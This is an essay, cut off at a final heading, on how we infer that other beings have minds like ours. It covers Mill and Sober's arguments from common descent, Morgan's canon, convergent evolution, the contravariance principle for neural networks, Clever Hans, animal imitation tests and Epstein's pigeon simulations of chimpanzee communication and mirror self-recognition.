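In 1865 John Stuart Mill asked how anyone knows that other people have feelings. He found three things in sequence in himself: something affected his body, he had a feeling, and he behaved in a certain way. He could observe only the first and last in other people, and he inferred that a feeling came between them, as it did in him. His argument therefore relied on similar bodies as well as similar behaviour.

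The usual objection is that Mill generalised from a single case. Owning a purple bow tie is no reason to conclude that everybody owns one. In *Evolution and the Problem of Other Minds*, Sober (2000) noted that counting each of one's experiences separately doesn't help, because they all come from one mind, like balls from one urn. Yet some inferences from one's own case seem sensible, such as that thirst makes other people drink. It would be silly, though, to infer from your own desire for spicy food that everyone walking down State Street at lunchtime wants it too.

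Sober answered that sample size matters less than how the two cases are connected. Suppose a worker tosses a coin and fills two urns with green balls if it lands heads and with red balls if it lands tails. If you then draw one green ball from the first urn, you know that every ball in the second is green. But if he tosses the coin separately for each urn, you could draw a thousand balls from the first and learn nothing about the second. So the sceptic who says that your mind is no guide to mine is making a factual claim that our minds are unconnected in the relevant way, and this claim may be false.

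A matching case can even count against a generalisation. The statistician I. J. Good imagined that we live in one of two worlds, each with a million birds that aren't ravens. The first also has a hundred ravens, all black. The second has a thousand black ravens and one white one. If we pick a bird at random and it is a black raven, we should favour the second world, where not all ravens are black, by about ten to one. Sober concluded that observations support a hypothesis only against a background of other assumptions. In the case of minds, we need to assume that something connects yours with mine, and common descent is the obvious candidate.

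### Inheriting a process

Suppose a person and an animal behave in the same way, and either of two internal mechanisms, M or A, could produce the behaviour. We know that people have M. Suppose also that the most recent common ancestor of the two species was equally likely to have either mechanism, and that each line of descent has a 0.9 probability of ending with the ancestor's mechanism and a 0.1 probability of ending with the other. These figures are invented too.

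The animal shares our mechanism if both lines kept the ancestor's or both ended with the other one. The probability is

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

For a more distant relative, if each line keeps the ancestor's mechanism with a probability of only 0.6, the result is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, hardly better than a coin toss.

Sober's general argument does not depend on these numbers. He assumes that descendants are more likely to have a mechanism M if their ancestor had it than if it didn't, that nothing in the process is certain or impossible, and that the lines evolve independently once they separate. Then finding M in ourselves makes it more probable that the animal has M, though Sober admitted that the argument does not show by how much.

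Other common causes can have the same effect. Children tend to speak Korean if their parents do, though they don't inherit the language genetically, and students of the same teacher often resemble one another.

However, the process itself has to pass from one system to the other, not only its results. *Steelmanning the Chinese Room Argument*, a LessWrong forum post by the pseudonymous writer cousin_it, describes an imaginary box that behaves exactly like a person. Its makers scanned a human brain and then optimised the resulting program to use less memory and computing time, keeping only its input-output behaviour the same. Although the program came from a brain, the optimiser could have replaced every step, so we have less reason to think that the box works as the brain did than if the makers had left the scan alone.

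### Morgan's canon against parsimony

C. Lloyd Morgan, a British psychologist, owned a fox terrier called Tony that could open the garden gate by lifting the latch with its head. Morgan had watched the dog learn. It first lifted the latch by accident while looking out through the railings, and needed many more attempts before it could do so quickly. A visitor who saw only the finished trick might have concluded that the dog understood latches. In the 1890s Morgan set out a rule, now called *Morgan's canon*, that we should not explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental faculty if we can explain it by a lower one.

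Many of Morgan's successors defended the canon as a preference for simple explanations. Morgan himself thought the simplest view of animals was that they are just like us, and he meant the canon to counteract that view. The primatologist Frans de Waal later used a similar idea of simplicity to argue against the canon, at least for our close relatives.

De Waal's argument is based on a method biologists use to work out family trees. For example, sparrows and robins have wings, but crocodiles do not. If the common ancestor of all three had no wings, a tree that makes sparrows and robins each other's closest relatives requires only one change, the evolution of wings, while a tree that puts robins closer to crocodiles requires at least two. Other things being equal, biologists prefer the tree with fewer changes.

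De Waal applied the same count to minds. Suppose that people and chimpanzees both show a behaviour that their remote ancestors lacked. If both species use mechanism M, it need only have evolved once, in a common ancestor. If people use M and chimpanzees use A, at least two changes must have occurred. The hypothesis that chimpanzees also use M is more *parsimonious*, meaning that it requires fewer changes.

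Sober accepted the argument but showed how easily it can fail. It works only if the behaviour is *homologous*, meaning that both species inherited it from a common ancestor. Some ants raid other colonies and put the captives to work, which biologists have called "slave-making". But ants and people did not inherit slave-making from a common ancestor, so parsimony gives us no reason to look for the same psychology in both. The argument also fails if the two species use different neural machinery, because each hypothesis then requires two changes, so neither is simpler.

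The argument also applies only to abilities that the shared behaviour requires. People have beliefs about other people's beliefs. If the behaviour chimpanzees share with us requires only beliefs about food, trees and other ordinary things, assuming that they also have beliefs about beliefs is no simpler than assuming that they do not. To apply the argument here, researchers would first have to find chimpanzees doing something that beliefs about ordinary things cannot explain.

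The canon has a weaker justification. It makes us less likely to credit an animal with a faculty it lacks, but more likely to overlook one it has. A rule that favoured the higher faculty would do the reverse, and Sober saw no reason in this to prefer either rule. In *Parsimony and models of animal minds*, Sober later likened the canon to a preference for models that need only the lower faculty when both kinds fit the data equally well, which makes it a tie-breaker. When two closely related species inherited the behaviour, I think their ancestry has already broken the tie, and de Waal is right. Tony is a poor counterexample because Morgan had seen how the dog learnt the trick, which was better evidence than either rule could supply.

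### The eye of the octopus

Similar features can also evolve separately, which biologists call *convergence*. Octopuses and humans both have eyes in which a lens focuses an image onto a retina. Their last common ancestor lived more than 500 million years ago and probably had no more than simple clusters of light-sensitive cells.

Despite this match, parts of the two eyes work differently. In the human eye, nerve fibres run across the front of the retina and leave through a hole in it, which creates a blind spot. An octopus has no blind spot, because its fibres leave from behind the retina. Light makes our receptor cells less electrically active and an octopus's more active. We focus by changing the shape of the lens, while an octopus moves the lens backwards and forwards.

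The two animals did inherit related light-sensitive proteins from a common ancestor, along with related genes that help build both kinds of eye. So whether common descent explains the similarity between the eyes depends on how closely we compare them. It explains the similar proteins but not the similar arrangement of lens and retina, and the chain of events in the receptor cells differs between the two animals.

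Darwin warned that features which suit an animal to its way of life are almost worthless for tracing its relatives, however important they are to the animal. Separate lines may evolve the same feature because it is useful. Shared features with no use are better evidence of common ancestry, just as shared copying errors are better evidence than shared correct readings that two manuscripts have a common source.

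Convergence can also be evidence that a problem has few good solutions. Fish and octopuses evolved their lenses separately, but both have nearly spherical lenses that are densest in the middle. A sphere of uniform material would bend light too sharply near its edge and blur the image. The likely explanation for the match is that there are few good ways to make a strong lens for use under water.

### When there are few ways to succeed

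McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, made a similar claim about thinking. He believed that the problems people face largely determine the structure of human intellect, so a Martian or a machine "will need similar structures to solve similar problems". He made an exception for human motives, which seemed to him to have many accidental features. He stated this opinion in a note, without arguing for it.

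If he was right, a shared problem might connect us with extraterrestrials and computers, in the way that water connects fish with octopuses. That could help answer Sober, who doubted that we can extrapolate from our own minds to extraterrestrials, or arguably to computers, because we share no ancestors with them.

Suppose that a task has k workable solutions and that each of two systems is equally likely to arrive at any of them. The chance that both arrive at the same one is 1/k, which is a half for two solutions and 1 in 100 for a hundred. But some solutions are usually easier to find than others. If the solutions have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance of a shared one is

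p₁² + p₂² + … + p_k².

If a problem has a hundred solutions but a search finds one particular solution nine times in ten, two independent searches have about a 0.81 chance of matching. So the chance of a match depends on how a system searches as well as on how many solutions there are.

Rakover (2023), in *Is a Conscious Robot a Scientific Hypothesis or Just a Faith?*, objected to inferring a similar mind from similar behaviour. He wrote that many different mechanical systems could imitate a person perfectly, so a robot that does so need not have a human mind. This is correct, but Mill's argument was never meant to make its conclusion certain. To show that the argument is weak, Rakover would need to show that many of the other mechanisms are possible in a system of realistic size, and that systems often use them.

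### The contravariance principle

In 2024 Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins turned the argument from few solutions into a principle for neuroscience, which they called *contravariance* because the number of solutions falls as the task gets harder. Many different neural networks can tell two simple shapes apart on a plain background, but far fewer can recognise a thousand kinds of object in ordinary photographs. A network and a brain that both manage the harder task are therefore more likely to do it in similar ways. Cao and Yamins advised neuroscientists to study difficult, natural tasks instead of simplified ones.

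They counted one task as harder than another if every solution to the first also solves the second, so the harder task cannot have more solutions than the easier one. But it may still have many, and they may be very different. For example, asking a pupil for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to any n rules out a memorised answer, but not adding the numbers one by one or using the formula.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, acknowledged that the earlier argument did not mathematically define difficulty or the size of the set of solutions. They proved a more exact version for networks built in layers. In the simplest kind they considered, each unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive and zero otherwise, so its response has a bend where the total is zero.

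Two networks are *weakly aligned* at a layer if some fixed linear formula, which may mix units together, converts one's activity into the other's. They are *strongly aligned* if the units also match one by one, apart from their scale. If two networks are weakly aligned both just before the bends and at the next layer, the units whose bends affect the next layer must match, even though weak alignment seems much easier to achieve than strong alignment. A linear formula cannot remove a bend, so those bends must occur in the same places in both networks.

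This gives a measure of difficulty without counting solutions. Let d be the number of units in a layer, and let m be the smallest number of those units whose bends a network of that design can use and still do the task. Then at least a fraction m/d of the units must match units in the other network. If the layer has 1,000 units and the task needs the bends of at least 800, then at least 800 units have a match.

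Another theorem shows that if two networks are even only weakly aligned at the last layer, and neither has redundant units, the alignment extends back through the earlier layers. The exceptions have zero probability when the networks' settings are spread evenly over all the possibilities. Yamins and Nayebi concluded that convergence between artificial networks and brains is probably inevitable for hard tasks and networks without redundancy.

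The mathematics clarifies the idea, but the conclusion about brains depends on conditions that nobody has verified. Yamins and Nayebi named two themselves: brains and networks must have little redundancy, and learning must not favour the exceptional cases. They speculated that brains might avoid redundancy to save energy. The theorem also assumes more than matching answers. It requires a linear formula that relates the activity in the two networks' last layers, and networks can put the same label on every photograph without such a formula existing. The theorem also compares networks of broadly the same design, so it cannot exclude a solution of an entirely different kind.

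Experiments on artificial networks give the principle some support. Yamins and Nayebi cite work by Ann Huang and colleagues, who trained networks several times from different starting points. On harder tasks, the trained networks' patterns of activity were more alike, so there were fewer solutions at that level, but their connection strengths varied more.

Comparisons with brains are less encouraging. Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026), in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, tested 47 vision models against brain scans of ten people who had watched more than a thousand short videos. The models that matched the scans best included one trained to predict missing parts of videos, one trained to pair images with text, and one trained to work out three-dimensional shape. For most brain regions, several models did about equally well. With linear formulas, the best models predicted a person's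 brain activity at least as well as other people's brain activity did.

Höfling and colleagues added a stricter test to check whether very different training had led to the same solution. Each region of the visual cortex resembles some regions more than others, and this pattern is very similar from one person to the next. A model of a region should reproduce that region's pattern. Even the top-ranked models often failed to, and models that had seemed equivalent now differed sharply. This result doesn't contradict the theorem, because the models had learnt different tasks and may contain plenty of redundancy. But it shows that inferring a shared process from the first set of scores would have been premature.

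### Counting the solutions

Researchers who argue that a shared process is likely because few solutions exist usually can't count all the solutions. They know which ones they have found, and may take their many failed attempts as a sign that few others exist. The number also depends on how finely solutions are distinguished, since two versions of Euclid's method can count as one solution or two.

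Independent arrivals at the same solution seem to be the best substitute for a count, but they can also mislead. Birds, bats and insects evolved flapping flight separately. In 1850 every animal that could fly under its own power flapped its wings, and a naturalist might reasonably have concluded that nothing else would work. Aeroplanes later flew with fixed wings and propellers. No animal had evolved this method, perhaps because a part that spins freely on an axle is hard to grow. The three groups had converged because of both what flight requires and what bodies can grow, and the second limit does not apply to aeroplanes.

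## How do animal experiments separate copied results from shared processes?

We can't list every process that might produce an animal's behaviour, but we can compare two candidates by looking for a situation in which they would lead to different results. Psychologists learnt how important this is from studying a horse.

In 1904 crowds gathered in a Berlin courtyard to watch a horse called Clever Hans answer questions by tapping his right forefoot. His owner, a retired schoolteacher named Wilhelm von Osten, had taught him for years. Hans seemed able to add, read, recognise musical notes and name the day of the week on which a date fell. He also answered several people besides von Osten, which made deliberate trickery unlikely.

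### A horse that watched people

Pfungst's *Clever Hans* describes how he and the psychologist Carl Stumpf tried to find out how the horse answered questions. In the most important tests, the questioner did not know the answer. An experimenter held up a card with a number on it so that only Hans could see it. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans heard both. They then repeated the tests with a questioner who knew the answers.

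| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when the questioner did not |
|---|---|---|
| Tapping the number on a card | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a named word in a row of placards | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

Hans's correct answers when the questioner knew the answer are almost no help in deciding whether he could add, because he could have got them either by adding or by taking them from the questioner. If he could add, he should also have been right when nobody else knew the answer.

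Von Osten thought Hans's hearing was so good that he could pick up questions asked silently. When von Osten blocked the sound with a placard or thick ear-muffs, Hans got 19 of 20 answers wrong. When he left a gap for the sound to get through, Hans got all 28 right. Pfungst repeated these tests and found that Hans answered just as well when nobody asked the question at all, even silently.

Pfungst then fitted Hans with large blinders and stood beside him. Hans gave two correct answers on the 35 trials when he certainly could not see Pfungst, and answered correctly on 89 per cent of the 56 trials when he certainly could. Earlier tests with smaller blinders had been less clear, because Hans kept straining to see round them, and on 39 of the 108 trials nobody could tell whether he had succeeded. He answered 72 per cent of those 39 correctly. Anyone who counted these trials as blind would have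 found him right about half the time without seeing the questioner, and concluded that he did not need to see the questioner to answer.

Pfungst watched von Osten closely and discovered what Hans was looking at. People who had just asked a question bent forward very slightly to watch the horse's foot, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they jerked their heads up a little without knowing it, and he stopped. Von Osten's movements were the smallest of all. This would also explain why Hans's mistake in the ear-muff trials was always to tap too many times. If von Osten expected him to fail, he may not have made the movement that Hans took as a signal to stop.

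Two observers with stopwatches timed the questioner's head movement and the horse's reaction. The head nearly always moved first when Pfungst or another questioner was tested, but the order was less clear for von Osten, whose movements were hard to see. Pfungst got more convincing evidence by making the movements on purpose. He asked for 13 but stayed bent until Hans had tapped 20 times. When he asked for the sum of 3 and 4, Hans tapped 14 times because Pfungst did not move until then. In 26 tests of this kind, Hans tapped for as long as Pfungst stayed bent. Hans even started tapping when Pfungst stooped to write a note.

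Hans's mistakes had helped convince people that he was thinking. Sometimes he was out by one, like a child who had miscounted. Sometimes he began another tap but drew his foot back before it touched the ground, as if he had just remembered the answer. Pfungst could explain both mistakes by the timing of the questioner's head jerk. If the jerk came slightly late, Hans stopped his foot in mid-air, and if it came later still, he could not stop the extra tap. These mistakes were therefore poor evidence of counting, because a horse that reacts about a third of a second after a signal will often be out by one.

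The questioner added the numbers, and Hans turned a movement of the questioner's head into a number of taps. Together they could do arithmetic, though Hans could not, and the crowd mistakenly looked for the whole process inside the horse.

### Copying what happened or copying what someone did

When an animal gets the same result as one it has watched, it may have learnt to do so in several ways. Suppose a young chimpanzee watches an older one rake in fruit with a stick, and soon afterwards does the same. It may have copied the older animal's movements, which psychologists call *imitation*. Or it may have learnt that a stick can bring fruit closer and found its own way of doing this. That is *emulation*, or reproducing a result without copying the action that led to it. Or the older animal may only have drawn its attention to the stick, and the young chimpanzee worked out the rest by trial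 and error.

In 1993 Katherine Nagell, Raquel Olguin and Michael Tomasello gave chimpanzees and two-year-old children a rake that could pull in an object in two ways. Some watched a person use it one way and some watched the other. The children used the method they had seen. The chimpanzees learnt something from watching, because they did better than chimpanzees that had seen no demonstration, but they used the rake the same way whichever demonstration they had watched. They seem to have noticed what the rake could do and ignored how the person handled it.

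This experiment is a *two-action test*. Two demonstrators use different actions on the same object to get the same result, and each observer watches only one demonstrator. If observers tend to use the action they saw, interest in the object cannot explain their choice of action, because both groups saw the same object and reward.

In 1965 B. V. Dawson and B. M. Foss ran a version of the test with budgerigars, which could reach food by removing a lid with the beak or the foot. The observer birds used the method they had watched, but there were only five of them. When Bennett Galef and colleagues repeated the experiment in 1986, they found a weaker effect that soon faded. Chana Akins and Thomas Zentall got clearer results in 1996 with Japanese quail. Some birds watched another quail press a small plate by pecking it, and others watched a quail step on it. The observers mostly pressed the plate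 the way they had seen.

The design depends on how closely the two results match. A lid pushed off with a foot may move differently from one pulled off with a beak, and an observer might copy the lid's movement rather than the bird's. In that case the two actions would have produced different results, even though both removed the lid. The quail experiment largely avoids this problem because the plate goes down either way.

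Experimenters can also use a *ghost display*, in which a hidden thread or motor moves the object without any animal acting. If an observer learns as much from this as from a live demonstrator, it does not need to copy an action to learn the task. In 2008 Lydia Hopper and colleagues showed chimpanzees and children a small door that slid left or right by itself to reveal a reward. On their first attempt the chimpanzees tended to push the door in the direction it had moved, but unlike the children, they did not keep to that direction afterwards. In an earlier study by the same group, chimpanzees learnt a harder task, which involved using a stick, by watching another chimpanzee but not by watching a ghost display.

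When chimpanzees learn from a ghost display, in which the stick moves by itself, that is good evidence of emulation. If they fail to learn the harder task this way, the failure is weaker evidence that they had to imitate, because a stick moving by itself is strange and they may pay less attention to it than to another chimpanzee eating. Some experimenters therefore put a second animal beside the apparatus, where it does nothing except collect the reward.

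Even a well-designed two-action test can contain a cue that the experimenters overlooked. Cecilia Heyes and Gerard Dawson reported in 1990 that after watching another rat push a joystick to the left or right, rats later pushed it in the same direction. Both directions required the same kind of movement and earned the same food, so the rats seemed to be imitating. Later experiments by Heyes and others found that the demonstrators had left scent on the side of the joystick they pushed, and that the observers were probably following this scent rather than copying what they had seen, much as Hans had relied on something other than the question he heard.

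### The transparent box

Experimenters can also separate the two kinds of copying by adding useless actions to a demonstration. An animal that copies actions should copy the useless ones too, whereas one that copies only the result should leave them out, provided it can tell they are useless.

Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten used this idea in 2005. They tested twelve young wild-born chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda and sixteen children aged three and four. A person showed each of them how to get a reward out of a box with a stick. The demonstrator first pushed the stick into a hole in the top of the box several times, which did nothing because a barrier separated the hole from the reward. The demonstrator then opened a door at the front and used the stick to fetch the reward.

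One version of the box was opaque, which hid the barrier. With this box the chimpanzees usually copied the whole routine, including the useless stabs through the top. The other version was transparent, which showed that the stick never got near the reward. With this box the chimpanzees mostly skipped the useless actions and went straight to the door, but the children still copied the useless actions.

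Chimpanzees and children did much the same thing with Horner and Whiten's opaque box, but the transparent box showed that what the chimpanzees copied depended on what they could see of the mechanism. With only the opaque box, Horner and Whiten might have concluded that both were copying in the same way. They thought that chimpanzees prefer to emulate, and copy more of a demonstration if they cannot tell which parts matter. They suggested that children are more sensitive to convention, and may also pay more attention to the demonstrator's actions than to their results.

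Other researchers have questioned whether the chimpanzees imitated the demonstration with the opaque box. Chimpanzees often poke sticks into holes without being shown how, so the demonstration may have taught them only where to put the stick. In 2012, Claudio Tennie, Josep Call and Tomasello tested whether chimpanzees would copy an action they did not already perform. The chimpanzees did not copy it. If that is typical, "imitation" may be too strong a word for what the chimpanzees in Uganda did, although they still treated the two boxes differently.

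The comparison is also not quite fair, because the children watched a member of their own species and the chimpanzees watched a human. In a later experiment, Zanna Clay and Tennie showed 46 bonobos and 77 children a person making pointless movements before opening a box. Many of the children copied the movements, and none of the bonobos did. This supports the claim that children and apes differ, but the demonstrator was again human.

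Psychologists now call the children's behaviour *overimitation*, and disagree about why it happens. Derek Lyons and colleagues reported in 2007 that children kept doing it even after they had practised spotting "silly" actions and been told to leave them out. Lyons's team proposed that children who see an adult act on an unfamiliar object automatically assume that each deliberate action is part of how the object works. Ben Kenward found in 2012 that preschool children protested when a puppet left out the useless step, which suggests that they saw the step as a rule to follow. A child who has misunderstood the box and a child who is being polite will both poke the stick through the top. Overimitation may also vary between societies. Mark Nielsen and Keyan Tomaselli found that it was common among Bushman children in the Kalahari, while Richard Berl and Barry Hewlett found much less of it among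 the children of Aka hunter-gatherers in the Congo Basin.

### Two pigeons in conversation

The experimenters so far started with an animal's behaviour and tried to find out what produced it. A Harvard group around the behaviourist B. F. Skinner instead took behaviour that other psychologists had explained by an ape's mind, and set out to produce it in pigeons by means the researchers controlled.

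Their first target was a 1978 report by Sue Savage-Rumbaugh, Duane Rumbaugh and Sally Boysen about two chimpanzees that had learnt geometric symbols for eleven foods. One chimpanzee watched an experimenter hide some food. The experimenter then asked it, in front of the second chimpanzee, what the food was, and it pressed the button with the right symbol. If the second chimpanzee then asked for the food by its symbol, both got it. Savage-Rumbaugh and her colleagues described this as the first symbolic communication between two non-human primates.

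Epstein, Lanza and Skinner (1980), in *Symbolic Communication Between Two Pigeons (Columba livia domestica)*, described a similar exchange between two birds, Jack and Jill, at neighbouring keyboards separated by a clear partition. Jack began by pecking a key marked WHAT COLOR? Jill put her head through a curtain, where she could see a red, green or yellow light hidden from Jack, and then pecked the key marked R, G or Y. Jack pecked a key marked THANK YOU, which gave Jill grain. He then looked at the letter she had lit up and pecked the key of that colour, which gave him grain too.

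Before they met, each bird trained separately for about five weeks, in sessions of one to three hours. Jill learnt to name colours that she could see, and the experimenters then moved the lights further back and gradually closed the curtain. Jack learnt to match letters to colours, then to ask for a letter, then to reward the answer. Jill had a one-in-three chance of picking the right letter at random, and Jack had the same chance of picking the right colour, so random pecking would succeed on 11 per cent of trials. The birds succeeded on more than 50 per cent in their first session together, and on more than 90 per cent after living in the same chamber for five days.

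The experimenters then covered Jill's letters. Over 135 trials Jack's accuracy fell to 30 per cent, about what he would get by picking one of three colours at random. So Jill had not been telling him the colour by some movement or sound. Electrical equipment ran the trials, which ruled out a human giving cues as von Osten had. The pigeons' task was in one respect harder than the chimpanzees', because the second chimpanzee could succeed by pressing the same symbol as the first, while Jack had to choose the colour that corresponded to a letter.

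Epstein and colleagues called this exchange a "natural conversation", then explained it in terms of reward. Jack pecked WHAT COLOR? because one of the letters had regularly lit up afterwards, and when a letter was lit, pecking THANK YOU and then the matching colour had earned him grain. Jill looked behind the curtain because, whenever the WHAT COLOR? key was lit, looking there and then pecking a letter had earned her grain. They added that a similar account would explain the chimpanzees' behaviour and comparable human language.

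The explanation is clearly right for Jack and Jill, because the experimenters had built up every step themselves. Their exchange also shows that exchanging symbols is not enough to establish that the chimpanzees intended to inform each other. But it does not show that the chimpanzees had no such intention, let alone that reward explains why a person answers a question. Epstein later wrote that the study was more a demonstration than a serious simulation.

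Epstein (1981), in *Animal Communication*, noted that Jack and Jill later learnt each other's roles. Epstein (1981), in *On Pigeons and People*, reported that when he and Skinner removed the partition and put each bird in alone with both keyboards, it soon settled into a routine that nobody had taught it. The bird checked the hidden colour, pecked the matching letter although it did not have to, walked across to the other keyboard, often looked back at the lit letter, and pecked the right colour. It seemed to be using the letter as a reminder. When the experimenters took away the curtain, exposing the colour, the birds stopped pecking the letters. They began again when the curtain returned. This is better evidence of what the letters did for the birds than the original conversation was, because the birds pecked the letters only when the colour was hidden.

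### The mirror test

The American psychologist Gordon Gallup used a test that seemed harder to pass by training. In 1970 he put four young chimpanzees in front of a mirror for 80 hours over ten days. Epstein and Koerner (1986), in *The Self-Concept and Other Daemons*, report that the chimpanzees at first treated the reflection as another animal. From about the third day they did this much less, and began to use the mirror to pick their teeth and groom parts of their bodies they could not otherwise see.

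Gallup then anaesthetised the chimpanzees and painted a red mark on the brow ridge and the top of the ear, using a dye that they could neither smell nor feel once it had dried. In half an hour without the mirror, he saw only one touch to a mark. In half an hour with it, each chimpanzee touched its marks four to ten times, and some inspected their fingers afterwards. Two marked chimpanzees that had never seen a mirror before did not touch their marks.

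Six macaques failed the same test after 168 hours with a mirror, and another failed after 2,400 hours. Gallup concluded that chimpanzees have a concept of self and monkeys do not. He asked how an animal could know whom it was seeing in a mirror if it did not know who it was.

In 1981, Epstein, Lanza and Skinner responded to him with an experiment on three pigeons. Over ten days, they gave each bird two separate kinds of training. Without a mirror, the bird learnt to look for blue stick-on dots on its own body and peck them for food. It also learnt to use a mirror. While the bird faced the mirror, a blue dot flashed briefly on the chamber wall, and the bird got food if it turned round and pecked the place where the dot had been. The birds spent less than fifteen hours with the mirror and never saw a dot on their own bodies in it.

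The experimenters stuck a blue dot on each bird's breast and put a white bib round its neck. The bib covered the dot if the bird bent its head to look, but when the bird stood upright, the dot showed in the mirror. None of the three birds pecked at the dot during three minutes with the mirror covered. In the first three minutes after the experimenters uncovered it, the birds moved their beaks towards the hidden dot a total of 29 times, without receiving any food. One bird also had a trial with a bib and no dot, and it did not peck at its breast when it could see the mirror.

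Epstein and Koerner pointed out that this was more than ten times the rate at which Gallup's chimpanzees had touched their marks. We can learn little from this comparison because the pigeons had just spent days earning food by pecking blue dots, while the chimpanzees had no such reason to keep touching a spot of dye.

According to Nautilus, the 1981 paper had a tone that mocked Gallup, and it concluded that we should not attribute the result to a pigeon's "self-awareness". The paper disputed the inference from passing the mirror test to having a concept of self. If three pigeons can pass after some lessons with blue dots, then passing does not require whatever Gallup meant by a concept of self, unless pigeons have one too.

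### What a trained copy can show

Epstein (1984) noted in *Simulation Research in the Analysis of Behavior* that psychologists often suspect certain experiences lead children to behave in a certain way, but cannot ethically raise children without those experiences to find out. They can, however, give the same experiences to an animal that would not normally behave that way. If the animal then does so, they have what Epstein called a "plausibility proof". It shows that the experiences can produce the behaviour, though they may not be what produced it in children.

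He compared this with Stanley Miller and Harold Urey's experiments in the 1950s, which imitated what people then believed were the conditions on the early Earth and produced amino acids. The result made one account of the origin of life more credible, though it did not prove that life began that way, and geologists later revised their picture of the early atmosphere.

Epstein did not think every animal trained to look clever meets this standard. A circus animal that wears glasses and turns pages looks like a reader, but the print does not affect what it does. He therefore proposed five conditions. The learning principles the experimenter uses must also apply to people, and the behaviour must look similar and occur for roughly the same reasons. The simulation is better if the animal's body and brain are more like ours, and above all if people have actually had the experiences in question.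 Epstein's idea of a true simulation is close to what Adler called replication.

One objection is that the pigeons show one way to produce the behaviour, but not the way the chimpanzees came to it. Nobody gave Gallup's chimpanzees food for touching dots or for finding lights in a mirror. They learnt from the mirror alone, and used it to groom themselves before anyone marked them. A pigeon that needs two courses of training to find a mark on its body with a mirror may be doing it quite differently.

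Epstein and Koerner replied that it is misleading to describe only the pigeons as trained. Chimpanzees and children learn all the time without teachers, and before they pass the test they have learned to touch themselves and found out how mirrors work, the same two skills the pigeons were taught. A chimpanzee that happens to clean its teeth in front of a mirror can see its hand move and feel the food come loose, which rewards it for following the image. On this account, chimpanzees differ from pigeons mainly by learning faster from such consequences.

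Epstein also conceded most of the objection. He wrote that it would be fatuous to claim that similar behavior in pigeons and people must have the same causes, and that people may not need conditioning to do what the pigeons did. He thought the mirror experiment met his own fifth condition well in one respect, because chimpanzees and children do have both skills beforehand, but poorly in another, because they learn to use mirrors just by being near them.

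This is a reasonable defence of a modest claim, but Epstein could not show that the third condition was met. It requires the pigeon and the chimpanzee to act for roughly the same reasons, and he and Gallup disagreed about why the chimpanzee touches its brow. The experimenters knew why the pigeons pecked but could only assume that the chimpanzees' reasons were similar.

Epstein himself had made this kind of objection to computer models of the mind. In *On Pigeons and People* he complained that a programmer can write many different programs to do the same job, so a program that behaves as people do need not work as they do. The objection also applies to training. He could answer that his simulations were about an animal's history, not its inner workings, and he did say the method would be useful even if we knew nothing about what was inside the pigeon. But then even a perfect simulation would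 leave the process in the animal's head unknown, and Gallup's claim was about that process.

Monkeys pose a more specific problem for the two-skills account. Epstein and Koerner mention an experiment in which rhesus monkeys touched a mark on their stomachs, which they could see directly, but ignored one on their eyebrows even after more than 1,000 hours with a mirror. They also mention rhesus monkeys that learnt to use mirrors to handle objects. The species therefore seems capable of both skills, but the monkeys did not combine them as the pigeons had. Epstein and Koerner suggested that monkeys move too fast to discover how their movements relate to the image, and that they may go on reacting to it as a rival. Either might be true, but the first explains why a monkey would not learn to use a mirror, not why one that could use it for other objects would fail to use it for its own face.

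Epstein and his colleagues got their best evidence about causes from a different problem, in which they varied what each bird had learnt. The German psychologist Wolfgang Köhler had watched a chimpanzee called Sultan move a box towards a banana that hung out of reach, climb on it and pull the banana down, which Köhler called insight. Epstein's group taught pigeons to push a small box towards a target and, separately, to climb on a fixed box and peck a toy banana. They then hung the banana out of reach and put the box some distance away. One bird looked back and forth between the two, pushed the box under the banana, climbed up and pecked it, all in less than a minute.

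Epstein reported that birds that lacked either skill did not solve the problem. Birds that had learnt to push the box towards a target, but had never learnt to peck the banana, did not push the box towards the banana. After they learnt to peck it, they did. These comparisons show which experiences a pigeon needs, not just that some set of experiences is enough. Finding out whether Sultan needed them too would require the same comparisons with chimpanzees.

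### Repeating the mirror result

Other researchers had mixed success in getting pigeons to pass the mirror test. In 1982 Beth Gelhard, Susan Wohlman and Roger Thompson told a conference that they had failed with two birds, and Gallup cited this as a failure to replicate. Epstein and Koerner replied that the three had never reached a proper test, because they had great trouble with the training and gave up on one bird after nearly a year. Epstein and Koerner also said Thompson had told them he did not doubt the original result, and they cited an unpublished study by Carl Cheney in which all four pigeons passed.

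Thirty years later, *Self-recognition in pigeons revisited* (2014) argued that an animal can fail the test because it does not touch itself or cannot use a mirror, so failing may not show whether it recognises itself. Behaviorist Book Club, a website that summarises research on behaviour, lists the study as having a positive outcome with two birds. The effect seems to be real, but the published evidence comes from very few pigeons, and experimenters do not always find the training easy.

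Monkeys can also learn more from training than Gallup would have expected. In 2015 Liangtang Chang and colleagues in Shanghai sat rhesus monkeys in front of a mirror and shone a mildly irritating laser on their faces, so that they felt something at the spot where they saw the light. After a few weeks the monkeys touched marks they could see only in the mirror and could not feel. Back in their home cages, five of the seven also began to use mirrors to look at parts of their bodies they could not normally see, without being rewarded for it.

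A match in behaviour that the training did not aim at is better evidence of a shared process than a match in the trained response, because we would not expect a narrow trick to produce it. If a pigeon used the mirror to preen feathers it could not otherwise see, that would be much harder to explain by its lessons with blue dots. Gallup's chimpanzees had used the mirror to groom parts of their bodies they could not otherwise see before he marked them. Epstein and Koerner acknowledged that their pigeons had acquired only one of the usual signs of self-awareness.

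## Do neural networks that match human behaviour work as people do?

Epstein planned his pigeons' lessons step by step, but nobody plans the steps that a *neural network*, a program made of many simple connected units, follows to produce its outputs. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections until the outputs are close to those the network's makers want. If they want human outputs, such as the next word of a text that a person wrote, the network will match people to some extent whatever process it ends up using.

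### Two clocks

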